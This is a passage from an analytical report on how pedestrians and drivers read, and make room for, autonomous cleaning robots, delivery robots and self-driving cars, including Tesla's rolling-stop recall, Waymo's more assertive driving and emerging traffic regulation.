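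Much of this would be good advice around human drivers too, and the warning about sudden starts might have helped the family. But it also leaves bystanders to make up for the cars' unreadable behaviour, by moving in ways the software can interpret and treating a stopped car as if it could set off at any moment. A pedestrian who took that warning literally could never cross in front of a driverless car that had stopped for her.

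The advice for drivers behind a stopped car is harder to follow safely. San Antonio says they may need to go around it. That makes sense if the car is stuck, but if it has stopped for a pedestrian, a driver who pulls out may hit her. The driver may be unable to tell from behind why the car stopped.

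## Cleaning and delivery robots among people on foot

Someone on foot can usually walk around a stopped robot, while a driver behind a stopped car may have no safe way past it. The pedestrian loses a second or two, and nobody reports it. To find out what happens in such moments, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), two of whom had studied the YouTube rides, recorded six hours of video at a large European airport for *Walking with Robots*. They filmed two kinds of floor-cleaning robot, one chest-high and one hip-high, working among passengers during the day.

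The researchers picked out 40 incidents and transcribed 22 clips moment by moment. As with the YouTube videos, the clips can't show how common trouble is, and the researchers say the robots moved without problems much of the time. They organised the difficulties around three questions that people on foot continually answer about one another: where are you going, who are you with, and what are you doing there?

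### A halt in the middle of the hall

The first question came up when a couple and an unrelated mother and child met a robot while crossing a hall. If it had kept going, it would probably have cleared their path before they reached it. Instead it stopped directly in front of them, and they stopped too. This was the halting problem again, because they could not tell whether the robot was letting them pass or was stuck.

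After a few seconds they walked around the robot, the couple on one side and the mother and child on the other. The robot then set off into the path the mother and child had just chosen. The mother pulled at the child's hand and they almost ran to get past, while the robot turned slightly towards them. The couple looked back and stared.

People on foot avoid each other by responding to each other's movements. When a woman veers left, she gets out of your way and shows you which side to leave free. Brown and colleagues point out that the robot did the opposite of what her movement called for. The video can't show why the robot set off, but a planner that checked only whether the space ahead had cleared would behave this way.

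### A café queue and a couple's luggage

In the second episode, three people were queuing at a café when a robot turned towards the small gap between the first and second. They saw where it was heading and made room. The man at the front stepped forward, and the two women behind him stepped back. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side. The second person moved further away, but the robot still didn't take the gap. Its steering wheel spun fully right, then fully left, and it went around the far side of the queue, where the third person had to get out of its way.

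Anyone who recognised the queue would have known not to drive through it and seen that there was only a counter on the other side. But these people were a different kind of group from a family. They may never have met, and they were connected by the order in which they were waiting.

In the third episode, a robot was cleaning outside a busy toilet, moving back and forth about a metre from the doors. A man was waiting there with luggage on the floor beside him. When his companion came out, the robot started driving between the couple and their bags, and they had to grab the bags and step back. It later stopped right in front of the toilet door.

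People understand this scene immediately, partly because they have all waited for someone and kept an eye on a suitcase. A robot has no such experience to draw on. Csibra and Gergely's warning about reading others by imagining oneself in their place therefore applies in reverse here, with the robot trying to read people.

Brown and colleagues treat all three episodes as failures to move in a way that others can understand. But clearer signals would have helped some of these people much more than others. An arrow projected on the floor could have warned the mother which way the robot was about to go. Outside the toilet, people could already see that the robot was cleaning, and it was still in their way. An arrow pointing through the queue would have made the robot's intention clear, but driving through the queue would still not have been what people expect of a competent cleaner.

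### Safe but in the way

The airport considered the robots a success. They mostly avoided collisions, saved the cleaners time and helped the airport look modern, and the delays they caused were short. Brown and colleagues argue that this isn't good enough.

They argue that public places keep working because people adjust to small disruptions, so a robot can appear to fit in when the people around it are adapting to it. One robot was cleaning an empty gate area when a plane began to unload. It got stuck behind a luggage trolley in the stream of passengers, who had to walk around it until a supervisor drove it away by hand. The cleaners regularly did this sort of work, positioned and maintained the robots, and sometimes went over floors that a robot had already cleaned.

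They also argue that an emergency stop can prevent a collision and still create a new obstacle, as it did in the hall. This seems to me the better supported of their two arguments, because it doesn't depend on how much passengers minded. The researchers interviewed cleaning staff but not passengers, so they inferred the "small everyday frustrations" from what people did on video. Some of those people looked amused.

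### Making room without noticing

*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) calls this kind of adjusting "accommodation work", meaning the ordinary things people do so that a robot can get by. The team filmed Starship delivery robots, six-wheeled boxes about knee height, in Milton Keynes and Northampton, and one researcher spent a week observing the robots in Tallinn.

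In one clip, a restaurant worker is putting traffic cones around an open basement hatch when a robot approaches. He pulls his trolley in, waits, pulls it in further and puts down the next cone only once the robot has room to pass. The whole encounter takes about ten seconds. Elsewhere, a window cleaner stops work and steps aside, but the robot slows down where a person would have hurried through. He tells it to hurry up and gives it a little kick.

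Most people reacted less visibly. They turned sideways, lifted a bag or changed course slightly, and seemed to pay the robot little attention. Pelikan and colleagues warn against taking this for approval, since people can accommodate a robot they don't accept.

Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, used the same fieldwork to look at how people walk. They cite an old sociological observation that someone walking alone is expected to go around people walking together. In these encounters, the groups went around the robots. Three people on a wide pavement bent their line into an arc to avoid one. On a narrower pavement, a pair went into single file and squeezed between a post and the road. Someone pushing a buggy moved close to the shopfronts to leave space, but the robot kept coming across, and the person had to stop and blew out their cheeks.

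At the entrance to a shopping centre, a robot braked hard because someone had walked across its path. A second person, who had been waiting for the robot to pass, thought it was letting them go first and started to walk. The robot then set off towards them. Lee and colleagues' participants made the same kind of mistake in the virtual street when they thought a car slowing for a traffic light was slowing for them.

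### What collision counts leave out

The nearest thing to an accident in the British footage happened when a robot braked so sharply that its back wheels left the ground, although nothing visible was in its way. A pedestrian walking behind it threw out an arm and stayed upright.

Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, watched a trial of small delivery robots in Pittsburgh for 25 hours and saw no collisions or near collisions. The trial's records list 17 incidents over six months. In at least 13, someone kicked, tipped over or defaced a robot, or threw it in a bin. Only two of the 17 were collisions, one with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer.

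The observers also saw disruption that does not appear in such records. When two dogs barked at a robot, their owner stepped into the street to keep them away from it. A cyclist swerved around her, and two people behind her slowed down. Even if somebody had reported the cyclist's swerve, they might not have mentioned the robot.

Weinberg and colleagues describe a better measure, from a study of delivery robots on an Arizona campus. Researchers recorded swerves, sudden stops, and the time between a person or robot leaving a spot and the other reaching it. They found that many encounters could easily have ended in a collision. But this measure still misses pedestrians who notice the robot early and take a different path, because they don't swerve and they leave a long gap. The robot therefore looks safer as people get better at accommodating it.

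None of these studies measured the total delay, which could be trivial or substantial. A robot that caused no accidents but delayed 500 passengers an hour by three seconds each in a busy hall would take up 25 minutes of their time for every hour of cleaning.

Some people also find it harder than others to step aside. A woman in a wheelchair who met one of the Pittsburgh robots on a crossing gave it full marks for safety, explaining that it stops when something is in its way and "won't move again until the other thing has moved". This simple rule let her predict what the robot would do. It would not have worked for the robot in the airport hall, which started again while people were still going around it. She was also only one person on a quiet route, and the observers rarely saw other disabled people near the robots. In an earlier Pittsburgh trial, a robot had blocked a kerb ramp.

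Stopping and waiting can also cause problems. One robot stopped for a mother and four children, and the children gathered around it to see why. They blocked the pavement for more than a minute while she tried to get them to move on.

### "Let me pass by"

A robot can also make its intentions clear and still leave all the adjusting to people. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) spent two weeks walking alongside delivery robots in Seoul, one week in a crowded business district and one in a quieter area on the outskirts. Companies had been running robots in both places for over a year, so the novelty had largely worn off.

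People consistently gave way, and the robots rarely did. When a person blocked its path, a robot sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice asking to be let past. It did neither for dogs, boxes or other robots. A companion paper, *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026), describes a robot that honked repeatedly at someone handing out leaflets who was looking at a phone, but silently went around a barking dog. So the robots could go around obstacles at least some of the time, but their software made them ask people to move instead. Cheon and Shin call this pattern "robot privilege".

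The voice message is an unusually clear explicit signal because it states both what the robot is doing and what people are being asked to do. A pedestrian who hears it and jumps aside would count as a success on most measures of legibility, which track how quickly people understand a robot, not who has to give way.

People who worked on these streets had learned to predict the robots in more detail. A delivery driver moved his cart at lunchtime because he knew two robots would come past together. A security guard said their "eyes" couldn't see sideways, so corners were the problem. The leaflet distributor said, "That thing only goes straight. People go around." A passenger who meets a cleaning robot once between flights has no chance to learn its behavior in this detail.

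How people felt about the robots depended on the time of day. Office workers on their way to lunch complained that a robot was in the way, while others coming back patted it. Surveys taken at noon and at two o'clock might differ quite a lot on how well the robots fitted in.

Company employees in ordinary clothes followed the robots with controllers, adjusted their routes and speeds, and hid when customers came to collect their food. As in the hidden-driver studies, people were partly reading the behaviour of an employee they hadn't noticed.

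### How walking differs from traffic

Pavements and airport halls have few written rules about who goes first. Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians, and the Seoul robots operated under a two-year exemption from road traffic regulations, but laws are unlikely to cover something as specific as driving between a man and his suitcase. A robot among people on foot therefore has to rely much more on what people expect, which depends on what everyone nearby is doing.

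Low speeds make mistakes less harmful, as they did at the Stanford car park. If a bump from a slow cleaning robot is only as bad as losing ten minutes, a pedestrian who would lose five seconds by waiting can accept a 1 in 120 chance of being hit. She can reasonably walk around a robot without understanding it. This helps explain why unreadable robots cause so few injuries and why there is so little pressure to improve them.

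Groups make the problem harder because a robot could keep a safe distance from every individual and still drive through the middle of a family. Trautman's cooperative planner uses only distance to measure how close two travellers are, so it treats a gap between two strangers the same as an equally wide gap in a queue.

Brown and colleagues propose three "strong concepts" to help designers, meaning ideas more general than a single example but more specific than a theory. "Sequentiality of movement" means treating each move as a reply to the last one and a cue for the next. A robot that needs a lift, for example, should stand so that people can see it is waiting for one, instead of just stopping nearby. "Membership categorization" means recognising how people relate to each other and to the place, for example as a family, a queue or someone at work, because that affects who should give way.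 "Scenic intelligibility" means working out what is going on from the place and people's activity there, so that a robot could tell a crowded gate from the same gate when empty.

They leave it to others to turn these ideas into software. Some pieces already exist. Roboticists published work on a robot that stands in line as early as 2002, and newer methods can predict which pedestrians are walking together. But besides recognising a queue, the robot has to know that it should clean somewhere else and come back later.

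A simpler remedy for the airport's cleaners is to run the robots at night, when the gates are quieter. Delivery companies have less choice because people order lunch when the pavements are full. At lunchtime, the Seoul robots frequently had to stop and honk.

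## Tesla's rolling stops and what traffic law asks of a machine

A junction with a stop sign, unlike an airport hall, has a written rule that every driver has learned. The Drive notes that most American states require drivers to come to a full stop. Many drivers only slow to a crawl when the junction looks empty, which Americans call a rolling stop. In October 2020, Tesla programmed some of its cars to do the same. The cars were running a test version of Full Self-Driving, software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises.

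### Seven conditions for not stopping

Tesla told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that the feature let a car go through an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles an hour (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2022).

The car rolled through a stop sign only if seven conditions held. The driver had turned the feature on, and the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles an hour. Visibility was good enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. The software had detected no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Otherwise the car stopped completely. Motor Authority reported that drivers got the feature by choosing the "Assertive" profile over "Chill" or "Average".

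Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to recall 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the rolling-stop feature, which it removed with a downloadable software update.

NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), the letter acknowledging the recall, explains in one sentence that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. It does not discuss the seven conditions, or whether anyone at the junction would have expected a full stop. Insurance Journal (2022) quoted the reply of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles an hour and went on only if the view was clear. But the speed cap in Tesla's own filing was nearly three times as high, and a car at that speed has about eight times the kinetic energy.

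### Driving like everyone else

The best argument for the feature is that it matched what people expect. Where most drivers roll through stop signs, the driver behind may expect the car in front to keep moving, and a full stop could surprise her. A similar argument applies to pushy driving in general. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* points out that a timid driver in heavy city traffic gets cut off repeatedly and makes little progress.

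Neither argument supports this feature much. It switched off when other cars were moving nearby, so it was no use in heavy traffic. The driver behind has to stop at the same line, so she should already be braking. How often she would be surprised depends on how many drivers roll through stop signs, and neither Tesla's filing nor NHTSA's letter gives a figure. The main benefit was probably saving the people in the car a second or two.

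A pedestrian who counts on the stop has more to lose. The car was supposed to stop if it detected her, so the feature endangered her only if the software missed her, perhaps because she was behind a parked van. A full stop is most valuable in that situation, because it gives her time to see the car and gives the car's sensors another chance to detect her. A Tesla using the feature would roll only if it had detected nobody, so the roll was a sign that it had missed her. But hardly any pedestrian could have known this, and one who trusted the stop sign would have seen the car slowing down and concluded that it was about to stop.

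A person who rolls through a junction makes that choice for one car, whereas Tesla's engineers made it for thousands. Suppose each of the 53,822 cars came to two apparently empty all-way stops a day, and the software missed a pedestrian at one in a million of them. About every nine days, one of the cars would roll towards someone it had not detected. Because the cars ran the same software, they might also keep making the same mistake at the same badly lit junction.

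Tesla could reply that each driver chose the setting and was supposed to be watching the road. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that NHTSA has said the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law. But drivers did not set the speed cap or decide which pedestrians were "relevant".

The problem continued after the recall. Fortune (2023) reported a further recall of 362,758 Teslas, partly because they might not come to a complete stop, and in 2025 cars in the new "Mad Max" mode reportedly failed to stop at stop signs. NHTSA also began investigating whether Full Self-Driving broke other traffic laws, such as by running red lights. A supervising driver needs legible behaviour as much as a pedestrian does, and in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked how the software signals to the driver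 what it is about to do, and whether it does so clearly and early enough for her to intervene.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

If machines are to drive as people do, someone has to decide which drivers they should match. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent in May 2024, lets the government authorise cars that can drive themselves "safely" and "legally". A car travels legally under the Act if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act's section *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the government to draw up principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

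The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from June, lists ten draft principles. The first is that self-driving cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. The fifth is that they should behave predictably, which includes acting in ways other road users understand and signalling their intentions clearly. The draft includes all three properties in this report but doesn't rank them.

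Under the tenth principle, a company that compares its car with human drivers should use data representing drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". This suggests that a company couldn't defend rolling stops by showing that most drivers make them, because those drivers wouldn't belong in the comparison. The first principle may also set a higher standard for cars than for people, because it covers the Highway Code's requirements and also its advice, such as giving way to pedestrians waiting at a zebra crossing.

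The department considered a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, but decided that early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met it. It instead describes careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour, as members of the public tended to do in workshops, though many of them found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. One respondent feared that a higher standard could make cars so cautious that human drivers around them would become more aggressive.

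None of this is in force yet. The principles were still a draft in September 2026, when the industry body ITS UK welcomed them in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*. The UK government plans to have the detailed regulations in place by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

### Citing a car with no driver

California's new rules focus on individual violations. An officer who stops a driverless car has nobody to ticket, so since 1 July 2026 she has been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), she can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers, and the company must forward it to the department within 72 hours. If she believes the car's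 driving put others at risk, she can request a priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

Under *Vehicle Code section 38752* (Public.Law), a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that fails to make those fixes. The DMV can also limit where, how fast and in what weather a fleet drives. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after cars repeatedly entered construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

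A company could therefore receive a notice if its driverless car rolled through a stop sign, even if everyone at the junction expected the car to roll. It probably could not receive one for the car that stopped beside the family at the kerb. The DMV may still learn about some lawful but confusing behaviour, because companies must now report hard braking and cars that become immobilised, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

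### A careful driver in numbers

Waymo (2026) has tried to define one part of careful driving precisely. Its Reference Driver (ReD) is a computer model of how a careful and competent person would try to avoid a crash. Waymo runs the model through the same situations as its own software and compares the results.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that keeps predicting how the next few seconds might go. If the current plan looks likely to end badly, a measure of surprise builds up, and when it reaches a threshold the driver looks for a better plan. In one run, the car ahead brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

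The simulated driver also assumes that others will obey the rules, for instance by staying in their lanes. Schumann and colleagues added this assumption because the driver would otherwise treat any car in the next lane as a threat and keep taking needless evasive action. The assumption weakens once another car breaks a rule, but that can be too late. When an oncoming car headed straight at it, the simulated driver still partly expected the car to return to its own lane, and crashed in 82% of runs. Most people in a matching simulator study crashed too. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans lowered its crash rate only to 52%.

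The researchers chose the model's settings to reproduce what people actually did, including their mistakes. That makes ReD a realistic model of attentive drivers, but Waymo decided that such drivers were careful and competent enough to serve as the standard. An earlier Waymo model of a human driver gives an idea of how demanding this kind of benchmark is. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared that model with Waymo's software using reconstructions of fatal collisions. In 16 conflicts, the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the modelled human removed 84%.

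Avoiding collisions is only part of good driving. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulated testing for concentrating on collision avoidance. A car could outperform ReD in every emergency and still leave pedestrians at every crossing unsure what it will do. Waymo thinks the model could be extended to everyday interactions between road users, which would make it more relevant to readability.

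### Rules that strangers can rely on

Schumann and colleagues' assumption also helps explain why obeying a rule can make a machine readable. A driver approaching a green light doesn't study every car waiting on the side road, because she expects them to stay there. A public rule gives strangers the same expectation before they meet, so neither needs to know how the other thinks or is built. People trying to predict HERB's reach had no such rule, and neither does a pedestrian who sees an unfamiliar light on a car.

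Traffic law helps people predict what a car will do only if they expect drivers to obey it. In a town where most drivers roll through stop signs, a newcomer who expects cars to stop will usually be wrong, and one make of car that always stops will not change that. People could still learn to trust that make, but its manufacturer would lose that trust if it taught its cars to bend rules, as Waymo has begun to do. Traffic law also leaves many details unspecified, such as how far short of a crossing a car may stop.

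*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that even pointless rules can be useful. It calls a rule "important" if obeying it directly benefits someone else and "silly" if it does not. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men are expected to use only dark feathers on their arrows. Bright ones would presumably fly just as well, but other villagers mock the one man who uses them. Anyone who sees the mockery learns that the villagers enforce their rules.

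The researchers simulated groups of 100 members who meet in pairs. At each meeting, an outsider can break a rule. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander, who either always punishes violations or never does. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. When the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing either way. Punishers lose a small amount at each meeting to signal that they punish, and anyone can leave the group for a payoff of zero.

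Without that cost, membership is worthwhile if more than half the members are punishers. Members have to estimate the share from experience. Suppose it is really 60%. In a settled group, members start as if they had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so meeting one more non-punisher lowers their estimate only from 60% to 59%. The researchers then made members less certain by having them start as if they had seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Their first estimate is still 60%, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 40%, and leaving starts to look sensible. Silly rules give them more chances to learn the true share, with nothing at stake for the victim.

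The researchers ran 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. After the loss of confidence, and when punishing others took little from a member's payoff, about 75% of the groups survived if nine in ten meetings involved silly rules, with about 50 members left on average. With fewer silly rules, the groups that survived lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. In settled groups, however, silly rules only lowered members' payoffs. If members lose 0.02 each time they show they are punishers, they lose 0.2 over ten meetings, which is as much as a victim can expect to gain from the one important meeting among them.

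Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count speed limits as important rules, and stop signs surely are too. But stopping completely at an empty junction is more like following a silly rule, because slowing from a few miles an hour to zero usually benefits nobody directly. Their result suggests that stopping could still be useful when people are unsure whether others will follow the rules, as they may be while driverless cars are new. The researchers ask whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignored silly rules would make human groups less robust, but leave the question open.

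The simulation differs from traffic in important ways. Members of the simulated group learn by seeing who punishes, while road users mostly see who complies. They can also leave the group, but few people can give up using roads. Nobody learns from a stop that nobody sees, which counts in favour of a feature that let cars roll only where they detected no one. Even so, people noticed the rolling stops, and according to The Drive, several Twitter users contacted NHTSA about them before the recall, much like the bystanders in the simulation who punish violations.

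## Waymo's more assertive robotaxis

Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project. According to Fortune (2015), human drivers rear-ended the project's test cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars drove too carefully. Chris Urmson, who led the project, called the cars "a little more cautious than they need to be". Google was already trying to make them drive more like people, for instance by creeping forward at stop signs.

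The robotaxis that later carried passengers in San Francisco were still very polite to other drivers. In the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) recalls that a Waymo would let another car go first when both reached a stop sign at the same moment. One regular passenger was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, and she avoided taking Waymos downtown. Fortune reported that city officials sent letters of protest to the state regulator in January 2023, after robotaxis had stalled traffic and swerved into the wrong lane.

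### Three stops in ten

Waymo's cars often failed to stop for pedestrians even before the company made them more assertive. In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, described stepping onto a marked crosswalk on his way to work, looking at the approaching Waymo and waiting to see whether it would stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he recorded more than a dozen that didn't in one week.

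Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes Fowler's account of more than 20 attempts to cross, in which about three Waymos in ten stopped. He tried in heavy and light traffic, with a second person, and with one foot out, but each worked only sometimes. Only darting into the street reliably made a Waymo stop. This is a small sample from one crosswalk. If 6 cars in 20 stopped, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%.

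Waymo told Fowler that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, and account for how fast and how close other vehicles are. But a careful pedestrian doesn't move forward until the car slows. The software can therefore mistake his caution for a lack of interest in crossing, and he learns that he has to step out before he knows whether the car will stop.

California law doesn't require him to do that. *Vehicle Code section 21950*, as published by Public.Law, requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian "crossing the roadway" in a marked crosswalk. A lawyer might argue that a man standing still isn't crossing, but he is waiting only because the car hasn't stopped. The same section forbids pedestrians from suddenly stepping into the path of a vehicle that is close enough to be an immediate hazard. So the one signal that worked for Fowler could be illegal if he gave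 it too late.

Waymo acknowledged that its cars could interact better with pedestrians, but did not admit to breaking any law. The cars were probably driving much as people do. The road had a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, and many human drivers also sped through the crosswalk, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. In the data that *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) analyses, 25% of drivers yielded where the limit was 35 and 44% where it was 30. The comparison is rough because yielding also varied with the crossing's markings, from 10% at unmarked crossings to 69% at those with two solid white lines.

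Waymo also said that one of its cars might not stop for a pedestrian if the cars beside it weren't yielding. There is a reasonable safety argument for this, because a stopped Waymo could lead a pedestrian to step into the path of a car in the next lane. California forbids drivers approaching from behind to pass a car that has stopped for a pedestrian, according to the City of San Ramon, but the pedestrian would be relying on them to obey.

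Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo should do the opposite and have its cars stop conspicuously, which might encourage other drivers to stop as well. In the same data on human drivers, 75% yielded when an oncoming vehicle yielded, compared with 3% when it didn't. That fits Koopman's suggestion, but it doesn't prove that one driver's stop causes the other's, because both drivers are responding to the same pedestrian on the same road.

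### "Confidently assertive"

By June 2025, Waymo's driving had visibly changed. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, took a San Francisco Chronicle reporter on a ride. Their Waymo started rolling forward at a crosswalk before the pedestrian had reached the other side. Riggs said he was seeing "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness", according to SFist.

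David Margines, a product director at Waymo, told the Chronicle that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because the car blends in and does what people expect of other humans on the road. Six months later his colleague Chris Ludwick told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said cars that are too passive become disruptive, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

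A simple model shows why busy streets make such a difference. Suppose that people step onto a crossing at random, one every *a* seconds on average, and that each takes *b* seconds to get out of the car's way. The car can go only once *b* seconds have passed without anyone new stepping out. Counting from when the first person steps out, its average wait is:

a · (e^(b/a) − 1) seconds

If someone steps out every 2.5 seconds on average and the car waits the full 10 seconds for each person to reach the far kerb, its average wait is 134 seconds. If everyone starts from the car's side and the car goes as soon as they have cleared its half of the road, which takes 5 seconds, the average wait falls to 16 seconds. So starting early can save a lot of time without the car having to intimidate anyone.

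But it can startle people who expected the car to wait. Marc Schreiber was walking to the gym when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. He told Bindley that he was "taken off guard" and guessed that Waymo had made the cars more aggressive. A human driver could have done the same thing without surprising him much, but he evidently expected something different from Waymos, and he preferred them when they followed the law strictly.

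Margines's argument works only if people judge a Waymo by what human drivers do. Someone who has seen a thousand Waymos is more likely to judge the next one by those, and a software update can suddenly make that experience misleading. The people who knew the cars best then have the most to unlearn, though the cars may eventually become predictable again.

### What the law says about each manoeuvre

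SFist describes the early start at the crosswalk as technically against the rules. It probably would violate the Washington statute in the opening example, but California's section 21950 doesn't set how long a stopped car must stay stopped. It requires a driver to yield, use "all due care" and slow down or do whatever else is necessary to keep the pedestrian safe. Whether Schreiber's Waymo broke the law therefore depends on how close it was to the pedestrian and how fast it pulled away.

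Ludwick's example of a difficult rule is the double yellow line. Drivers aren't supposed to cross one, but they also aren't supposed to obstruct traffic, and a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck can't obey both rules. A human driver would go around, and Waymo's cars now do too. This is the best case for Waymo's more assertive driving, because people expect the manoeuvre and can see the reason for it.

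Assertive driving has more mixed effects at four-way stops. When two cars arrive together, the one on the right is supposed to go first, but Bindley explained in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* that the more assertive driver usually does. A Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to take its turn, which is lawful and easier for others to predict. However, Bindley describes another Waymo that avoided waiting its turn by crossing alongside the car next to it. Drivers accept this "piggybacking", but the turn-taking rule doesn't allow it.

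Seconds later, the same Waymo changed lanes without signalling. California requires a signal whenever a lane change could affect another vehicle. Many human drivers skip it, but skipping it saves no time and gives up an easy way to tell others what the car is about to do.

Other incidents look more like mistakes than assertiveness. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. No other rule required the turn, and the Waymo employee who spoke to the officers through the car's loudspeaker was very apologetic. A San Francisco resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo making a rolling stop, the manoeuvre that Tesla had to remove in its recall. Waymo says its cars are supposed to stop completely.

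Robotaxis that drive less cautiously can still drive differently from people. One driver followed two Waymos that changed lanes at the same time in a two-lane tunnel, and said she had "never seen anyone switch lanes" there.

### The cost of always yielding

A car that always lets people go first also has a bargaining problem, which Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyses with game theory. Suppose that crossing first is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit costs 100. If the car will fail to yield with probability *p*, stepping out is worth:

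(1 − p) · 1 − p · 100 = 1 − 101p

This is positive whenever *p* is below 1/101, or just under 1%. If everyone knows that a car always yields, *p* is zero, so stepping out is always the better choice and the car always has to wait.

A penalty of 100 is much too low for a serious collision. With a realistic penalty, the pedestrian will cross only if almost certain that the car will stop, as in the opening example. Human drivers can therefore keep people on the kerb just by being slightly unreliable, but no company could defend deliberately making its cars equally unreliable.

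At a marked crosswalk this outcome is roughly what the law is meant to produce, since pedestrians already have priority there, although section 21950 also prohibits them from delaying traffic unnecessarily. The problem is more serious where cars have priority and people can step out anyway, though even there it isn't obviously bad for a city. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball thinks self-driving cars could encourage neighbourhoods built around pedestrians, but that their slowness in urban traffic might discourage people from adopting them.

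Fowler's experience suggests that Waymo had not solved the problem by yielding less often. The calculation depends on how likely the car is to keep going after someone steps out. Waymos often drove past Fowler while he stood at the edge, but they stopped when he darted into the road. Assertive driving of this kind therefore penalises cautious pedestrians, who wait for most Waymos, while a bold pedestrian who discovers that the cars will stop can still make every one of them wait.

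Soni and Fox propose people's dislike of having a car come very close to them as a milder deterrent than the risk of injury. They tested their game with 27 pedestrians, who each crossed 20 times in front of a real automated vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres a second, and participants had to take tiny steps to match. In the 572 recorded moments when the pedestrian and vehicle were in conflict, the pedestrian eventually went first 57% of the time.

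The participants behaved as if reaching the crossing point at the same time as the vehicle were only as bad as losing three seconds. That may reflect discomfort at being close to the vehicle, or that nobody expected it to hurt them. A safety operator stopped the vehicle three times, and the participants involved all said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive otherwise. This is direct evidence that some people act more aggressively when they know a machine will stop, but it comes from only three incidents in 540 crossings.

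Pedestrians also need to recognise an automated car to exploit it, and The Drive points out that Millard-Ball's analysis assumes they can. Suppose that robotaxis always brake for someone who steps out and human drivers fail to do so 5% of the time. If pedestrians can't tell the two apart, then with the original cost of 100, stepping out is worthwhile only once robotaxis make up more than about 80% of the cars. Waymo doesn't have this protection, because its white Jaguars with sensors on the roof are easy to recognise.

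### Do people take advantage of robotaxis?

The evidence suggests that pedestrians haven't generally done so. In June 2023, a reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides in San Francisco and found that pedestrians and drivers kept well away from the car. They seemed unsure whether it would slow for a crosswalk or how it would handle a four-way stop.

*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) compares pedestrians' dangerous encounters with automated and human-driven vehicles. The pedestrian gave way in 46% of avoidance events involving an automated vehicle and 37% of those involving a human driver. The bargaining argument predicts the opposite. The paper suggests that people are wary of automated vehicles because they don't know how the vehicles will respond.

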